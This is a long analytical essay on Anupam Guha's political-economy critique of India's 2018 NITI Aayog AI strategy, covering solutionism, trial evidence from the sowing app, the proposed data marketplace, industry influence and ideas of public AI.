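# Anupam Guha's critique of India's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence

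## The 2018 strategy and what Guha has said about Indian AI policy

In June 2018, NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper on how India should research, adopt and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Its slogan was #AIforAll. Anupam Guha, a computer scientist who teaches policy at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, argues that Indian AI policymakers mistake social problems for technical ones, treat data as property, and neglect workers and public ownership. Guha has made this case mostly in talks and interviews, and mostly about Indian policy in general.

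### How NITI Aayog came to write it

In 2015, NITI Aayog replaced the Planning Commission, which drew up India's five-year plans and had a say in how much money the states received. NITI Aayog is an advisory body with no such say over funding, but the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) counts it among the most important of the several agencies that make Indian AI policy.

The strategy followed earlier government work on AI, which SCC Online describes in *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission*. In August 2017 the government set up a task force on AI and the economy, which reported on 19 January 2018 and recommended a mission across ministries to coordinate AI work. In the 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister assigned NITI Aayog a national programme on AI to guide research and development in new technologies. On 8 February the Committee of Secretaries, a body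 of senior civil servants, asked NITI Aayog for a national strategy plan. The strategy came out four months later.

The strategy was motivated partly by economics and partly by concern for India's standing among other countries. Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, wrote in the introduction that a country with India's growth rate and population had a large stake in AI. According to the executive summary, the United States, Britain, France, Japan and China had already published their own papers, and India had to do the same if it wanted to lead.

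Since the beginning of 2018, NITI Aayog had been running trial projects in agriculture and health with AI companies, and Kant wrote that lessons from them fed into the strategy. In the acknowledgements, NITI Aayog gives four of its staff the main credit for the text. It also thanks Nvidia, Intel, IBM, the software industry's trade body NASSCOM, the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture, and a few researchers and entrepreneurs, and it mentions Accenture again for its "special contribution". No trade union, farmers' organisation or patients' group is on the list. NITI Aayog may have spoken to some such groups anyway, but the list is a fair guide to whose help it valued most.

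Although the paper's title suggests a finished strategy, Kant's introduction called it first a discussion paper, then a strategy document, then groundwork for a strategy still to come. It was meant to be an "essential pre-read", and NITI Aayog had deliberately left out costs and execution because wider consultation had to come first. In *Niti Aayog's Paper on AI is a good first step*, published the same week, Regidi (2018) also wrote that consultations would follow the paper and lead to final recommendations. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, welcomed the 115-page paper as a step towards a comprehensive policy.

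This limits what a critic can fairly hold against it. The lack of a budget is a weak objection to a pre-read. It is more useful to ask which problems NITI Aayog picked, whom it expected to solve them, and what it assumed, because a discussion paper influences policy mainly by settling these questions early.

### What the strategy proposes

NITI Aayog observed that companies had so far adopted AI mainly for commercial reasons, and held that a national strategy had to weigh financial returns against the wider good. Kant argued that India should aim at the "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth". NITI Aayog therefore looked for sectors where AI would have large externalities, meaning effects on people other than the buyer and the seller, because private firms acting alone would invest too little in them. Kant gave agriculture as an example.

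It settled on five sectors:

- healthcare, where the aim is wider access to good and affordable care;
- agriculture, for higher farm incomes, more output and less waste;
- education, for better access and better quality;
- smart cities and infrastructure, to serve a growing urban population;
- smart mobility and transport, for safer travel and less congestion.

The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence lists five barriers to adopting AI: a shortage of expertise, poor access to usable data, high costs combined with low awareness, weak privacy and security (India had no formal rules on making data anonymous), and too little collaboration. The list includes no reasons for keeping AI out of some tasks, and Guha's objection to "solutionism" is roughly about this omission.

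NITI Aayog proposed remedies to match these barriers. For research, it proposed a two-tier system, with Centres of Research Excellence for basic work and International Centres of Transformational AI to develop applications in partnership with companies. It also wanted shared computing facilities and an international research agency modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. For data, it proposed a National AI Marketplace, and for the workforce, retraining and new jobs such as labelling data. On ethics, it relied on fairness, accountability and transparency, the standard principles at the time, and proposed an ethics council at each research centre. The state was to be a "catalyst" that would support partnerships, open up infrastructure, fund research and create demand by seeking AI solutions to its own problems.

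The executive summary closes with several questions that NITI Aayog thought every society must answer for itself, including how to bridge the digital divide and which innovations deserve public money. So NITI Aayog's staff did see that political choices were at stake, but they left the questions open.

NITI Aayog took its forecast of economic gain from Accenture, which estimated that AI would raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. Accenture also helped to produce the paper and supplied the diagrams that explain what AI is and how it developed. The diagram on machine learning is from Nvidia, and a projection that world spending on AI would reach $57.6 billion in 2021 is from the market research firm IDC. None of this makes the growth figure wrong, but it is worth comparing with a second estimate because Accenture earns part of its income by advising on and installing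 AI systems.

The paper also presents India as a test-bed. Kant conceded that India was some way from producing pioneering AI of its own, and argued that a latecomer could gain by adapting what others had invented while it built up its research. He also argued that because India's social and economic problems are complex and varied, and other developing countries have similar ones, a system that works at scale in India should work elsewhere too. The executive summary describes India as a "garage" for emerging economies. Kant treated this argument as a premise and gave no example of such a transfer succeeding. He also did not discuss a problem with the test-bed metaphor, which is that failed tests of crop advice or medical screening harm farmers and patients, who may gain little if the product later sells abroad.

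### What came after it

Later documents filled in parts of what the 2018 paper had left open. Not all of them came from NITI Aayog.

- 2020: NITI Aayog circulated working documents on responsible AI for comment.
- 2021: It issued the resulting approach paper in two parts, the first on principles and the second on how to put them into practice.
- November 2022: It applied those principles to facial recognition.
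- March 2024: The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a funded programme under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.
- Early 2025: NITI Aayog published a discussion paper by its distinguished fellow Debjani Ghosh, *The State Of AI*, on recent shifts in the field.
- 15 September 2025: It launched a roadmap called AI for Viksit Bharat ("developed India"), with the finance minister present, as Governance Now reported in *NITI Aayog deploys AI to navigate the way to Viksit Bharat* (2025).
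- October 2025: It followed with a report on the threat to jobs in technology services, which Down To Earth discussed in *India's challenging AI predicament*, and another on informal workers.

According to Padaki and Roychoudhury (2025), in *Gauging AI impact on growth, job losses*, McKinsey drafted the September 2025 roadmap, so a consultancy again supplied the government's case for growth. The slogan "AI for All" also lasted. It was the theme of the summit that India hosted in February 2026, with delegations from over 80 countries, according to Rai (2026) in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. The slogan alone is poor evidence that the ideas behind it survived. Better evidence is that analysts of Indian policy at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, still treated NITI Aayog's "AI for All" as the approach to argue with. They argued that India also needed a strategy for competitiveness,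 whereas Guha criticises the approach from nearly the opposite position.

### Guha's route to policy

Guha trained to build the kind of systems the strategy covers. According to a personal page from December 2016, Guha was then a final-year doctoral student in computer science at the University of Maryland, working on problems that combine computational linguistics and computer vision. Guha's doctoral research was on coreference, specifically how a program can work out that two expressions, or a phrase and part of an image, refer to the same person, thing or event. Guha's publications from those years include a dataset built from quiz questions, a method for identifying paintings from verbal descriptions, and a study of how relationships between characters change during a novel, which won a best paper award at a leading language-processing conference in 2016.

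By May 2020 Guha was an assistant professor at IIT Bombay's Centre for Policy Studies, now called the Ashank Desai Centre for Policy Studies. Guha still holds that post, according to the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, where Guha is an associate faculty fellow. The IIT Madras centre lists Guha's subjects as AI, AI policy, and AI and labour. From 2021 to 2024 Guha held a grant to map the effects of AI on Indian workers.

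Guha calls this research the political economy of AI. Political economy is the study of who owns, who works, who decides and who gains in an economic arrangement. If a company offers farmers an app that tells them when to sow, an engineer will want to know whether the advice is accurate. A political economist will ask who owns the records of the farmers' fields, what the people who labelled the satellite images earned, who chose to optimise sowing dates, and who keeps the extra money if the harvest improves. The answers to those questions can be bad even if the app is accurate. Guha's technical training lends weight to remarks about what AI systems can and cannot do, but less to claims about wages or ownership, which need their own evidence.

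### The record of the critique

Guha does not name NITI Aayog or the 2018 strategy in any article, thread or interview found so far. His recorded statements are more general, and some relate much more closely to the strategy than others.

The earliest is a two-part video interview with the news site NewsClick. In the first part, *Artificial Intelligence*, Purkayastha asked Guha about the likely effects of AI on society and whether understanding them requires treating AI as a political issue. Guha dates the interview to 2018 and describes its subject as the politics of AI and the perils of solutionism. Without a month, it is impossible to tell whether the interview came before or after the strategy, so it can't be assumed to be a reply.

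A talk Guha gave on 15 January 2019 comes closest. It was held in New Delhi at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), an autonomous research institute under the Ministry of Finance, whose head had asked for the AI programme a year before. The discussant was Tarunima Prabhakar of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley. The two-paragraph abstract, titled *Critique of and Alternatives to the Extractive Imagination of AI* (Guha, 2019), begins with companies that sell "AI solutions" to problems without enough debate about whether the problems are technological at all. Guha argued that the sellers and their customers leave existing social relations unquestioned and can imagine AI only as property and as a way to speed up those relations. Guha called the relations "extractive", apparently meaning that some people draw value out of the work and lives of others.

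Guha then argued that critics of AI policy accept the same premises and fail to address power and ownership, because they concentrate on bias and transparency in systems as people use them now. The rest of the abstract lists the talk's topics: the limits of current policy thought in India, the weakness of universal basic income and robot taxes as remedies, the premise that data is property, and an alternative account of "work, wage, and public prosperity", which the abstract does not explain.

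"Current policy thought" almost certainly includes the 2018 strategy. In January 2019 the strategy was seven months old, and apart from the task force's report there was little other official Indian thinking on AI for the phrase to refer to. Other parts of the abstract may not refer to the strategy. The opening lines are about companies, and the passage on bias and transparency is about critics. That passage does fit NITI Aayog's reliance on fairness, accountability and transparency, but this is an inference from reading the two texts together, and Guha did not draw the connection in the abstract.

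After 2019 Guha focused more on the workplace. In May 2020 Guha took part in a webinar on employee surveillance during the pandemic, which Suno India turned into an episode of its podcast *Cyber Democracy*. Guha's 2021 workshop paper with Satyam Mohla and Bishnupriya Bagh is about how the AI industry affects women and men. In two lectures at a winter school, Guha argued that ethics is an inadequate framework for governing AI and proposed starting from labour and economic rights.

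The fullest printed record of Guha's own words on Indian regulation comes from an online discussion with the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, about Guha's paper on "digital Taylorism", the use of software to measure and direct each task a worker does. The Leaflet's *How does AI-surveillance at the workplace affect workers?* quotes Guha describing an "absolute policy vacuum" in India. Guha was answering a question about surveillance at work and meant a lack of binding rules. The examples were the missing law on facial recognition, a data protection bill that the government had watered down, and weakened labour laws. The remark is consistent with the existence of the 115-page strategy and its successors, because a discussion paper could not have supplied binding rules.

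## Whether India's social problems are problems for AI

Techno-solutionism means treating a social or political problem as one that a technology can solve, without first asking whether the problem is technical. This criticism can apply even when a tool works well, as one project in the 2018 strategy shows. The government of Andhra Pradesh worked with Microsoft to apply machine learning to data on pupils' gender, family circumstances, marks, schools and teachers. The system identified about 19,500 children in the government schools of Visakhapatnam district who were likely to drop out in the next school year. A critic of solutionism could accept that every prediction was correct and still ask what the list was for. NITI Aayog had already given several reasons why children leave school, including poor buildings, poor teaching, bad health and parents who migrate for work, and a prediction removes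 none of these. For children at risk, NITI Aayog suggested counselling, help from existing schemes and, in some cases, vocational courses.

### Guha's argument, step by step

The abstract of Guha's 2019 talk begins with a "narrative of inevitability", in which AI is coming and society can only adjust. NITI Aayog similarly wrote that its strategy aimed to guide "an inevitable wave of change". Guha objects that nobody has properly examined this narrative's premises.

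Two assumptions matter here. The first is that the problems companies sell AI to solve are technological, and the second is that existing "extractive" social relations can stay as they are. Guha thinks people should debate the first much more vigorously, along with what counts as AI, if only to avoid unforeseen consequences. If AI merely speeds up existing social relations, Guha expects inequality and insecure work to increase, and forms of oppression to become harder to change or even get worse.

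These claims need different kinds of evidence. Reading what policymakers wrote is enough to check whether they skipped the question of what is technical. The claim that Indian social relations are extractive is a much bigger one about the economy, and Guha asserts it in the abstract without arguing for it. The prediction about acceleration depends on this claim, since speeding up a fair arrangement would do little harm. Guha also writes of AI's "emancipatory potential", so the critique is not an argument against all use of AI.

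NITI Aayog itself came close to describing AI as an accelerant. It recommended thinking in terms of "AI + X", or "take an existing process, and add AI", where X could be driving a car or sowing seeds. It meant this as a caveat, because the AI of 2018 could do only the tasks it had been trained for and so could make existing processes more efficient but not overhaul them. The caveat was sensible as a description of the technology, but the formula also leaves X unchanged. NITI Aayog reported that fruit and vegetable growers sometimes get as little as 20% of the price. If X is that market, AI + X is a more efficient version of the same market.

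### Sowing advice in Andhra Pradesh

One case on which to test this is the "AI Sowing App", which NITI Aayog describes in a box in the strategy's farm chapter. Microsoft built the app with ICRISAT, a non-profit institute that researches crops for dry regions. It sends farmers text messages, readable on a basic phone, about when to sow, how to treat the seed and how much fertiliser to use. According to NITI Aayog, the app served more than 3,000 farmers in Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka in 2017, and yields rose by 10% to 30% depending on the crop. The wording is nearly identical to that of *Digital Agriculture*, a Microsoft promotional feature. Neither NITI Aayog nor Microsoft explained what they were comparing these yields with.

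The 30% figure comes from a 2016 pilot with 175 groundnut farmers in one part of Andhra Pradesh. ICRISAT's *New Sowing Application Increases Yield by 30%* describes the pilot in more detail. The developers combined 30 years of climate records with recent rainfall and a five-day forecast to calculate whether the soil would hold enough moisture for the crop, and advised sowing from 24 June. Other farmers had sown in the first week of June. Only about 8 mm of rain fell in the 31 days from 10 August, and the early crop suffered badly. ICRISAT compared selected plots of registered farmers with those of some unregistered farmers who had sown early.

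So the 30% is mostly the difference between sowing late and sowing early in a year when the early date turned out badly. A five-day forecast in June could not have predicted a dry August, although the climate records may have contained some information about when dry spells tend to come. A fairer comparison would have included all the unregistered farmers, whenever they sowed.

A better test came the following year, when the app had become the Intelligent Agricultural Systems Advisory Tool, or ISAT, according to an ICRISAT flyer. *Delivering climate risk information to farmers at scale* (Rao, Dakshina Murthy and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with 417 farmers in four villages of Anantapur, a district with drought in seven years out of ten. For comparison, the researchers matched each village with a nearby one that received no messages. Several of them worked for ICRISAT or Microsoft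 and so were testing their own product, but their results were less positive than the pilot's.

| Area | Groundnut yield with advice (kg/ha) | Yield without advice (kg/ha) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gooty | 1,118 | 716 | +56.2% |
| Kalyandurg | 939 | 741 | +26.7% |
| Kanaganapalli | 695 | 753 | −7.7% |
| Singanamala | 1,305 | 945 | +38.0% |
| All | 923 | 795 | +16.2% |

Rao and colleagues attribute most of the differences to planting dates. In Kanaganapalli, where the advice made no apparent difference, both villages had planted at about the same time. The Singanamala figure matters less than it seems, because most farmers there had planted castor after several failed groundnut seasons, and groundnut took up less than 12% of the planted area.

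A gain of 16% is worth having if it holds up over more seasons. However, farmers told the researchers that they needed about 1,000 kg per hectare to cover their costs. Farmers with advice still fell 77 kg short on average, compared with 205 kg for those without it, even though 74% of the farmers rated the season as good.

NITI Aayog blamed unstable farm incomes on uneven growth in agriculture, swings in world commodity prices, an unpredictable monsoon and inefficient domestic markets. Sowing advice helps with the monsoon, but it doesn't change the price of groundnuts or the cost of seed, which determine how large a crop a farmer needs to break even. NITI Aayog also wanted to use AI to forecast supply and demand, so that farmers would know as much as the middlemen. The forecasts would help farmers who can choose when to sell, but would be much less useful to those who have nowhere to store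 the crop or who owe money to the buyer.

The evidence goes against Guha on one point. More than 80% of the farmers Rao and colleagues consulted ranked variable weather as their biggest constraint, ahead of poor soil and pests. They depend on the weather partly because most of their land has no irrigation, and who gets water is a political matter as well as an engineering one. Even so, their problem was at least partly technical, and 96% wanted to keep receiving the messages, though about half of those wanted them only if they were free.

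The trial also fits Guha's claim that such tools leave social relations as they are. Most of the farmers surveyed were men, and Rao and colleagues noted that most women in the area had no access to a mobile phone. Labourers, who do not choose the sowing date, gained nothing directly. But the researchers collected no data on rents, debts or traders' margins, so the trial cannot test Guha's argument that such tools speed up extraction.

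Guha complains that nobody has settled what AI is, and the question matters in practice. Each week ISAT checked the past week's rain, the forecast for the coming week and the outlook for the next two. The team had written a message in advance for each of the eight possible combinations. In the strategy, NITI Aayog described rule-based programs of this kind as what people had used before modern neural networks. However, Microsoft listed machine learning among the components of the original app, and ICRISAT's *Intelligent Agricultural Systems Advisory Tool (iSAT)* now describes a mixture of AI and rules. The label makes no difference to a farmer, but it matters to a government deciding what to fund, because much of the benefit may have come from rain gauges, public forecasts and agronomists.

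### Too few doctors and teachers

NITI Aayog's best reply to Guha is that people are going without basic services now. India had 0.76 doctors per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends one. It had more than a million new cancer cases a year and barely 2,000 pathologists experienced in cancer, fewer than 500 of them experts. NITI Aayog proposed software to help ordinary pathologists make good diagnoses. The shortage may well have political causes, but training a specialist takes years, and it is hard to see why patients should wait if the software works.

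NITI Aayog did not propose AI as a substitute for public spending either. In the same chapter, it described a government insurance scheme for about 500 million people and a plan to upgrade 150,000 local health centres. It also reported that medical bills push about 63 million people towards poverty every year. Early diagnosis with AI may reduce those bills, but patients would still need a way to pay them.

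The reply is weaker where NITI Aayog turned a shortage into a problem of distribution. It attributed teacher vacancies mainly to teachers being in the wrong places, rather than to an overall shortage within a state, and so proposed an automated system for postings and transfers. Its example was Uttar Pradesh, which had 174,000 vacancies in elementary schools and a surplus of 66,000 teachers elsewhere in the state. But if every surplus teacher moved to a vacant post, 108,000 vacancies, or 62%, would remain. An AI strategy shouldn't be expected to contain a plan for hiring teachers, but NITI Aayog misread its own figures in a way that made the problem look more suitable for software, which is very close to what Guha means by solutionism.

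The sowing trial suggests that such tools also need human support. In two of the villages, the researchers gave a detailed presentation on climate risk and how to use forecasts, and 97% of farmers there used the messages to plan their work. In the two villages where they gave only a brief explanation, 46% and 79% did. Four villages are too few to prove this, but the result is a reason to pay for human advisers as well as software.

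Indian policymakers still tend to start from the technology. Scroll.in reported that in January 2025 the IndiaAI Mission invited proposals for Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. One criterion was that applicants identify "use cases that address societal challenges at scale". Under these terms, an applicant already has a model in mind and looks for a social problem it might apply to.

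### Whether the critics shared the premises

Guha also faults critics of AI policy, arguing that their focus on bias and transparency legitimises solutionism and shifts the blame for social problems onto technology. The reasoning seems to be that asking for a fairer system means accepting that there should be one. And if police records reflect prejudice against a caste, a campaign against the biased algorithm may fail to challenge the police.

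Guha named no critics in the abstract, but the reception of the 2018 strategy offers a way to check Guha's description of them. Some of the press hardly criticised the strategy. Sharma, in *Ministry of AI?*, a column in the *Business Standard*, called it "among the best researched documents" from a government agency. Regidi, a lawyer, was more critical and fits Guha's description well. Regidi welcomed the proposed data marketplace as a boost to research, but asked about the consent of the people whose data it would trade. Regidi also worried that a system for detecting tired drivers might mistake narrow eyes for closed ones, and that NITI Aayog wanted to let people sue only over actual harm. These are good questions about how to run such systems safely, but Regidi did not ask whether India needed them.

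Abraham and colleagues at the Centre for Internet and Society are harder to classify. Much of their response concerns fairness, transparency and privacy, and their complaint that NITI Aayog had left out manufacturing, services and defence amounts to asking for more AI. But they also wanted the government to stop companies from hoarding data and forming monopolies. They faulted NITI Aayog for ignoring the principle that publicly funded research should produce open software and open data, and argued that its plans for surveillance in smart cities conflicted with due process. They objected to using Indians as test subjects for technologies with unknown effects, and pointed out that rural electricity and decent roads also needed money.

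The clearest counterexample is *AI for All* (2019), which the Indian group Tandem Research wrote for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German political foundation. Tandem Research first published it in December 2018, a month before Guha's talk. The paper argued that NITI Aayog "overplays the potential of AI", and it called the matching of AI products to social problems "AI solutionism". It discussed bias, but also the concentration of power in a few technology companies and their growing influence over the state. One of its examples was manual scavenging, the cleaning of sewers and latrines by hand, which had killed over 200 people in the previous year. Hardly anyone was investing in machines to do that work. Arnab Kumar, one of the four NITI Aayog staff credited with the strategy, belonged to the group whose discussions led to the paper, so he had probably heard the objection.

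A month after Guha's talk, Aneja (2019) made a similar case in *The Problem With India's 'AI for All' Strategy*, written for Chatham House, a British think tank. Aneja wrote that AI was no "silver bullet" and could concentrate power. Aneja also questioned the quality of data, citing an Indian hospital group that had adopted IBM's Watson to advise on cancer treatment. Doctors warned of misdiagnosis because Watson's developers had trained it on American patients. On Guha's account, criticizing data quality would be the narrower sort of criticism. But Aneja argued that more data would not fix the problem until the informal systems through which most Indians get work and health care changed. Aneja was the founding director of Tandem Research, so the two critiques are not independent.

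Guha's description is therefore accurate for some of the press and for part of what Abraham and colleagues wrote, but not for everyone. Later critics have often started closer to Guha's position. Manjusha's *Navigating India's AI Governance Framework* (2025) discusses collective benefit and the authority to control before ethics. BehanBox's essay *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026) objects that Indian policy since 2019 has prized fast adoption, even though diffusion is "not an intrinsic public good".

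### From ethics to law

NITI Aayog followed the strategy with papers on responsible AI, which allowed critics to respond to its ethics directly. Its July 2020 draft derived its principles from the fundamental rights in the Indian constitution and proposed ethics committees and university teaching on AI ethics. In *Comments on the Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon praised the use of the constitution as a first for an Indian policy paper on AI. However, they called ethics "a limited lens" and asked how anyone would hold private companies to account when they carried out public functions. They also pointed out that NITI Aayog had confused the users of a system with the people it affects. When a police officer uses facial recognition, for example, the person who bears the consequences is whoever the officer stops.

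Mohandas and colleagues went on to recommend that the government consider a moratorium on AI in policing and the courts until its effects were clear. This counts against Guha's claim that such critics legitimise solutionism. They began with rights and accountability, said little about ownership, and still concluded that the state should perhaps not use AI at all in some areas.

In *Critical Analysis of "Responsible AI #AIforAll"*, Than, Gupta and Jauhar (2021) found that the approach paper that came out of the draft lacked Indian context and had a "deterministic framing". Determinism in this sense usually means treating the course of technology as given, so this criticism is close to Guha's remark about inevitability.

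Tandem Research argued in 2018 that nobody can enforce a code of ethics in court and that companies find it convenient to claim they regulate themselves, which is one reason to share Guha's doubts about governing AI through ethics. Binding law would answer that objection but would not by itself answer Guha's, that debates about ethics neglect labour and economic rights. A country could have strict laws on fairness and transparency and still leave wages and ownership unchanged. Guha still wants more public control, and The Leaflet presented Guha's discussion of workplace surveillance as an argument for democratic oversight of AI.

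The government has since moved some way towards legislation. In its governance guidelines of November 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology said that India needed no separate AI law. In February 2026 it required labels on deepfakes. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes this requirement as India's first binding rules specifically on AI. By July the ministry's top civil servant had changed position and said publicly that India should probably start considering a dedicated law.

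Pattanaik supports such a law, partly because the ministry can make and withdraw the present rules without a vote in Parliament. In March 2024 it told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, and about two weeks later, after protests from the industry, it dropped the requirement. Pattanaik also objects that almost all the existing rules apply to private companies, although the state can do as much damage. In Telangana, a government computer system confused a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name, and the family lost its subsidised rice. Thousands of other families lost their rations and had to prove their poverty to get them back. A law of the kind Pattanaik wants could have entitled the widow to an explanation and obliged an official to check the decision. Guha's objection would apply earlier, to the state's decision to use data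 matching to determine who was poor enough for subsidised rice.

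## Who owns the data and who builds the systems

A developer who wants software to read X-rays needs thousands of X-rays to train it on. In 2018 a few large companies held most of India's usable data, and much of the rest lay unused in clinics and government departments. NITI Aayog hoped a market would get more of this data to developers. Its proposed National AI Marketplace had one part for trading data, another for hiring people to label it, and a third for selling finished models.

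### How the marketplace would work

NITI Aayog gave the example of a diagnostic imaging centre whose scans could train a model. To build one, the centre would have to hire AI experts, rent computers and more or less become an AI company. In a formal market, it could instead get its patients' consent, have someone clean and label the scans, and sell them to a firm that builds models. Big technology companies were already buying data in private deals, and NITI Aayog thought they probably underpaid, because the sellers could not tell what their data was worth. Open prices would help the sellers, as well as start-ups that could not negotiate many separate contracts.

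NITI Aayog recognised that data is awkward to trade. A copy is worth as much as the original, so a buyer can resell it without paying the source. A dataset's value also depends on what the buyer already has: the health and school records of the same million people are worth more together than apart. NITI Aayog therefore suggested a decentralised exchange based on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. A ledger can record a sale but can't stop the buyer from copying the file after opening it. NITI Aayog hoped that firms would later be able to compute on data without seeing it, which would be a better safeguard.

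The government would mostly write rules on matters such as consent and anonymity. NITI Aayog considered the government "not equipped" to build marketplaces and wanted private operators to run them, although it accepted that the government might set up a first version. State-owned companies and public agencies would attract developers by posting the first problems and data.

In an appendix, NITI Aayog proposed that some data be shared freely rather than sold. Ministries would release climate, soil and speech data for public use. It also suggested that the government might oblige companies to share data for social good, such as travel patterns that would help city planners. These proposals fill less than a page, while the marketplace gets about ten.

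### Public money and private control

The research centres would have divided the work in a similar way. The Centres of Research Excellence, at the Indian Institutes of Technology and similar places, would do basic research on ₹50–100 crore each (a crore is ten million). The International Centres of Transformational AI, which would turn research into products, would get ₹200–500 crore each for their first five years, from the state and companies together. NITI Aayog called this second tier "industry-led", and its rules bear that out:

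- A new non-profit body, ICTAI Inc., would choose the centres and oversee them. The state would make the initial contribution, but independent members from the private sector would be in the majority on its management team.
- Each centre would have one corporate partner, which could own part of it.
- The partner would get access to good training data and computing facilities, and could count its spending towards corporate social responsibility.
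- The basic research centres would have incentives to commercialise their work through the industry-led ones.

One reason to involve companies is that they are generally better at turning research into something people can use, which NITI Aayog complained that Indian academics, working in silos, had few ways to do. But the public would provide much of the money, research, data and early demand, while private members could outvote the state on which projects to pursue. NITI Aayog postponed deciding who would own the resulting inventions, and it did not require publicly funded software to be open. It did say that intellectual property law should make innovators confident of profiting from their work, which is a fairly clear example of what Guha means by imagining AI as property.

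Companies from Nvidia to Accenture helped with the paper, but the acknowledgements don't show who suggested the marketplace or what advice NITI Aayog turned down. The credits inside the text reveal more about industry's influence on the proposals. NITI Aayog reproduced a McKinsey guide as its appendix on machine learning, and took much of its account of other countries' research policies from an Accenture report. It credited Nvidia for the box that proposes AIRAWAT, a national computing platform for AI that would need the kind of chips Nvidia sells. The box specifies the machine's power but doesn't estimate how much computing Indian researchers would use.

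The 2018 strategy proposed AIRAWAT, though the AI Now Institute dates the proposal to 2020. The government launched the machine in 2023, and according to the institute it runs on Nvidia chips. This is weak evidence of undue influence, because almost anyone building such a machine in 2023 would have bought from Nvidia, but it does show that a supplier helped describe what the public needed.

Another appendix is harder to reconcile with the strategy's stated aims. Kant had said the sectors were chosen for social benefits that private investors would neglect. There, NITI Aayog suggested that one way to choose sectors was to "follow the money" and see where venture capitalists and the largest technology companies were investing. If private firms underinvest in what society needs, their investments are a poor guide to which sectors the strategy should choose.

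### Three complaints about data

In the 2019 abstract, Guha questioned the premise of "data as property". People may object to the data trade for different reasons. In the case of the imaging centre, some may object that it sold the scans without asking the patients. Others may accept that the patients agreed, but think they should have been paid, or paid more. Still others may think that medical scans should not be sold at all, even with consent and payment.

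NITI Aayog's marketplace partly addressed the complaints about consent and price. Sellers would need patients' permission, and NITI Aayog thought patients might eventually get a share of the money. Whether patients would give permission freely is doubtful, since someone who needs a scan is in no position to argue over a form. The marketplace also could not satisfy someone who objects to any trade in data, because its purpose was to increase that trade.

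Guha's words come closest to this last objection, that nobody should ever buy or sell data. In the abstract, Guha wrote about power and ownership and did not mention consent or price. But Guha promised only an "exploration" of data as property and did not go as far as opposing all sales of data. NewsClick's *AI*, a column that quotes Guha, objects that companies trained image generators on artists' work without consent or pay, but that argument is the columnist's.

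Guha's abstract does not explain what is wrong with treating data as property, but NITI Aayog's description of data suggests a reason. If the value of data comes from combining it, one patient's scan is worth almost nothing alone, and most of the gain goes to whoever can combine a million scans. Paying each patient a fair price would not remove that advantage. A sale can also affect people who had no part in it, because a model trained on some patients' records can make predictions about others. Both are reasons to decide collectively how data is used.

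They don't rule out a market, though. Cleaning and labelling scans is tedious and expensive, and a small clinic may not bother unless someone pays. Opponents of the trade need another way to fund that work, most obviously public money.

### AI as a public good

The same NewsClick column, written after the release of ChatGPT, contains the most detailed version of Guha's alternative. The columnist writes that Guha wants people to treat AI as a "public good", and quotes Guha calling for international cooperation on AI policy, large, distributed and publicly funded research, "AI public-works" and education centred on AI. The columnist does not say where or when Guha said this. The phrase "public good" appears in the columnist's introduction, not in the quotation, so it may not be Guha's own.

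Guha does not define AI public works in the quoted passage. Public works are usually things like roads and canals that the state builds for general use. By analogy, a public body might build and maintain speech recognition for Indian languages and let anyone use it.

Economists define a public good differently, as something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be kept from using. Street lighting is the usual example. AI models fit this definition only partly. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips and electricity, and whoever supplies them can charge for access. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares this to a library so big that readers can't find anything without hiring a guide. The books are free, but in practice only people who can pay the guide can use them.

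Guha seems concerned with who pays for AI, who owns it and who decides what it is for. This is close to "public AI", which *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) defines as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. A bed in a government hospital is public in this sense, although economists would not call it a public good because only one patient can use it at a time. A model that a company lets anyone download is close to a public good in the economist's sense, but the company can still decide alone whether to release the next one.

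Indian officials also use the phrase "public good", for purposes that Guha would probably oppose. The AI Now Institute reports that the IT ministry's 2022 draft data policy applied it to government data. In 2023 a working group at the ministry proposed a national platform for sharing such data, which the institute thinks would help the government make money from it. The minister said that only Indian start-ups would have access.

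NITI Aayog came closer to Guha's position when it proposed a "CERN for AI", which it called "People's AI", to work on problems common to many countries. Governments and large American and Chinese technology companies would pay for it together, but NITI Aayog did not specify how much say the companies would get in return.

### Surveillance

A state that owns data and AI systems can use them to watch its citizens. The AI Now Institute wrote that India's public data platforms had significantly harmed citizens' rights. Vipra (2024), in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?*, argued that a government's freedom to impose its wishes on its own people is not a measure of digital sovereignty. One of Vipra's examples is DigiYatra, an airport facial recognition system that its promoters present as public infrastructure. In April 2026, The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence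 and India's Industrial Strategy* still listed mass surveillance among the harms that needed regulation.

Public ownership may not benefit the public. The central government is building Agri Stack, a set of databases and platforms for farming. According to Vipra, farmers' groups have opposed it because it relies on flawed land records and ignores unequal landownership. Vipra expects Agri Stack mainly to open up agriculture to large companies.

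Guha does not answer this objection in the NewsClick quotation, but Guha's position allows an answer. Private ownership does not prevent state surveillance, because the state can buy surveillance systems from companies. NITI Aayog listed face detection and object tracking for the police among the things public authorities might look for on the marketplace. Much of the research Guha wants could also be done without sensitive data. A model of crop disease, for example, needs pictures of leaves. "Distributed" research also suggests that many universities and institutes would run their own projects, rather than one ministry keeping all the data in a single database.

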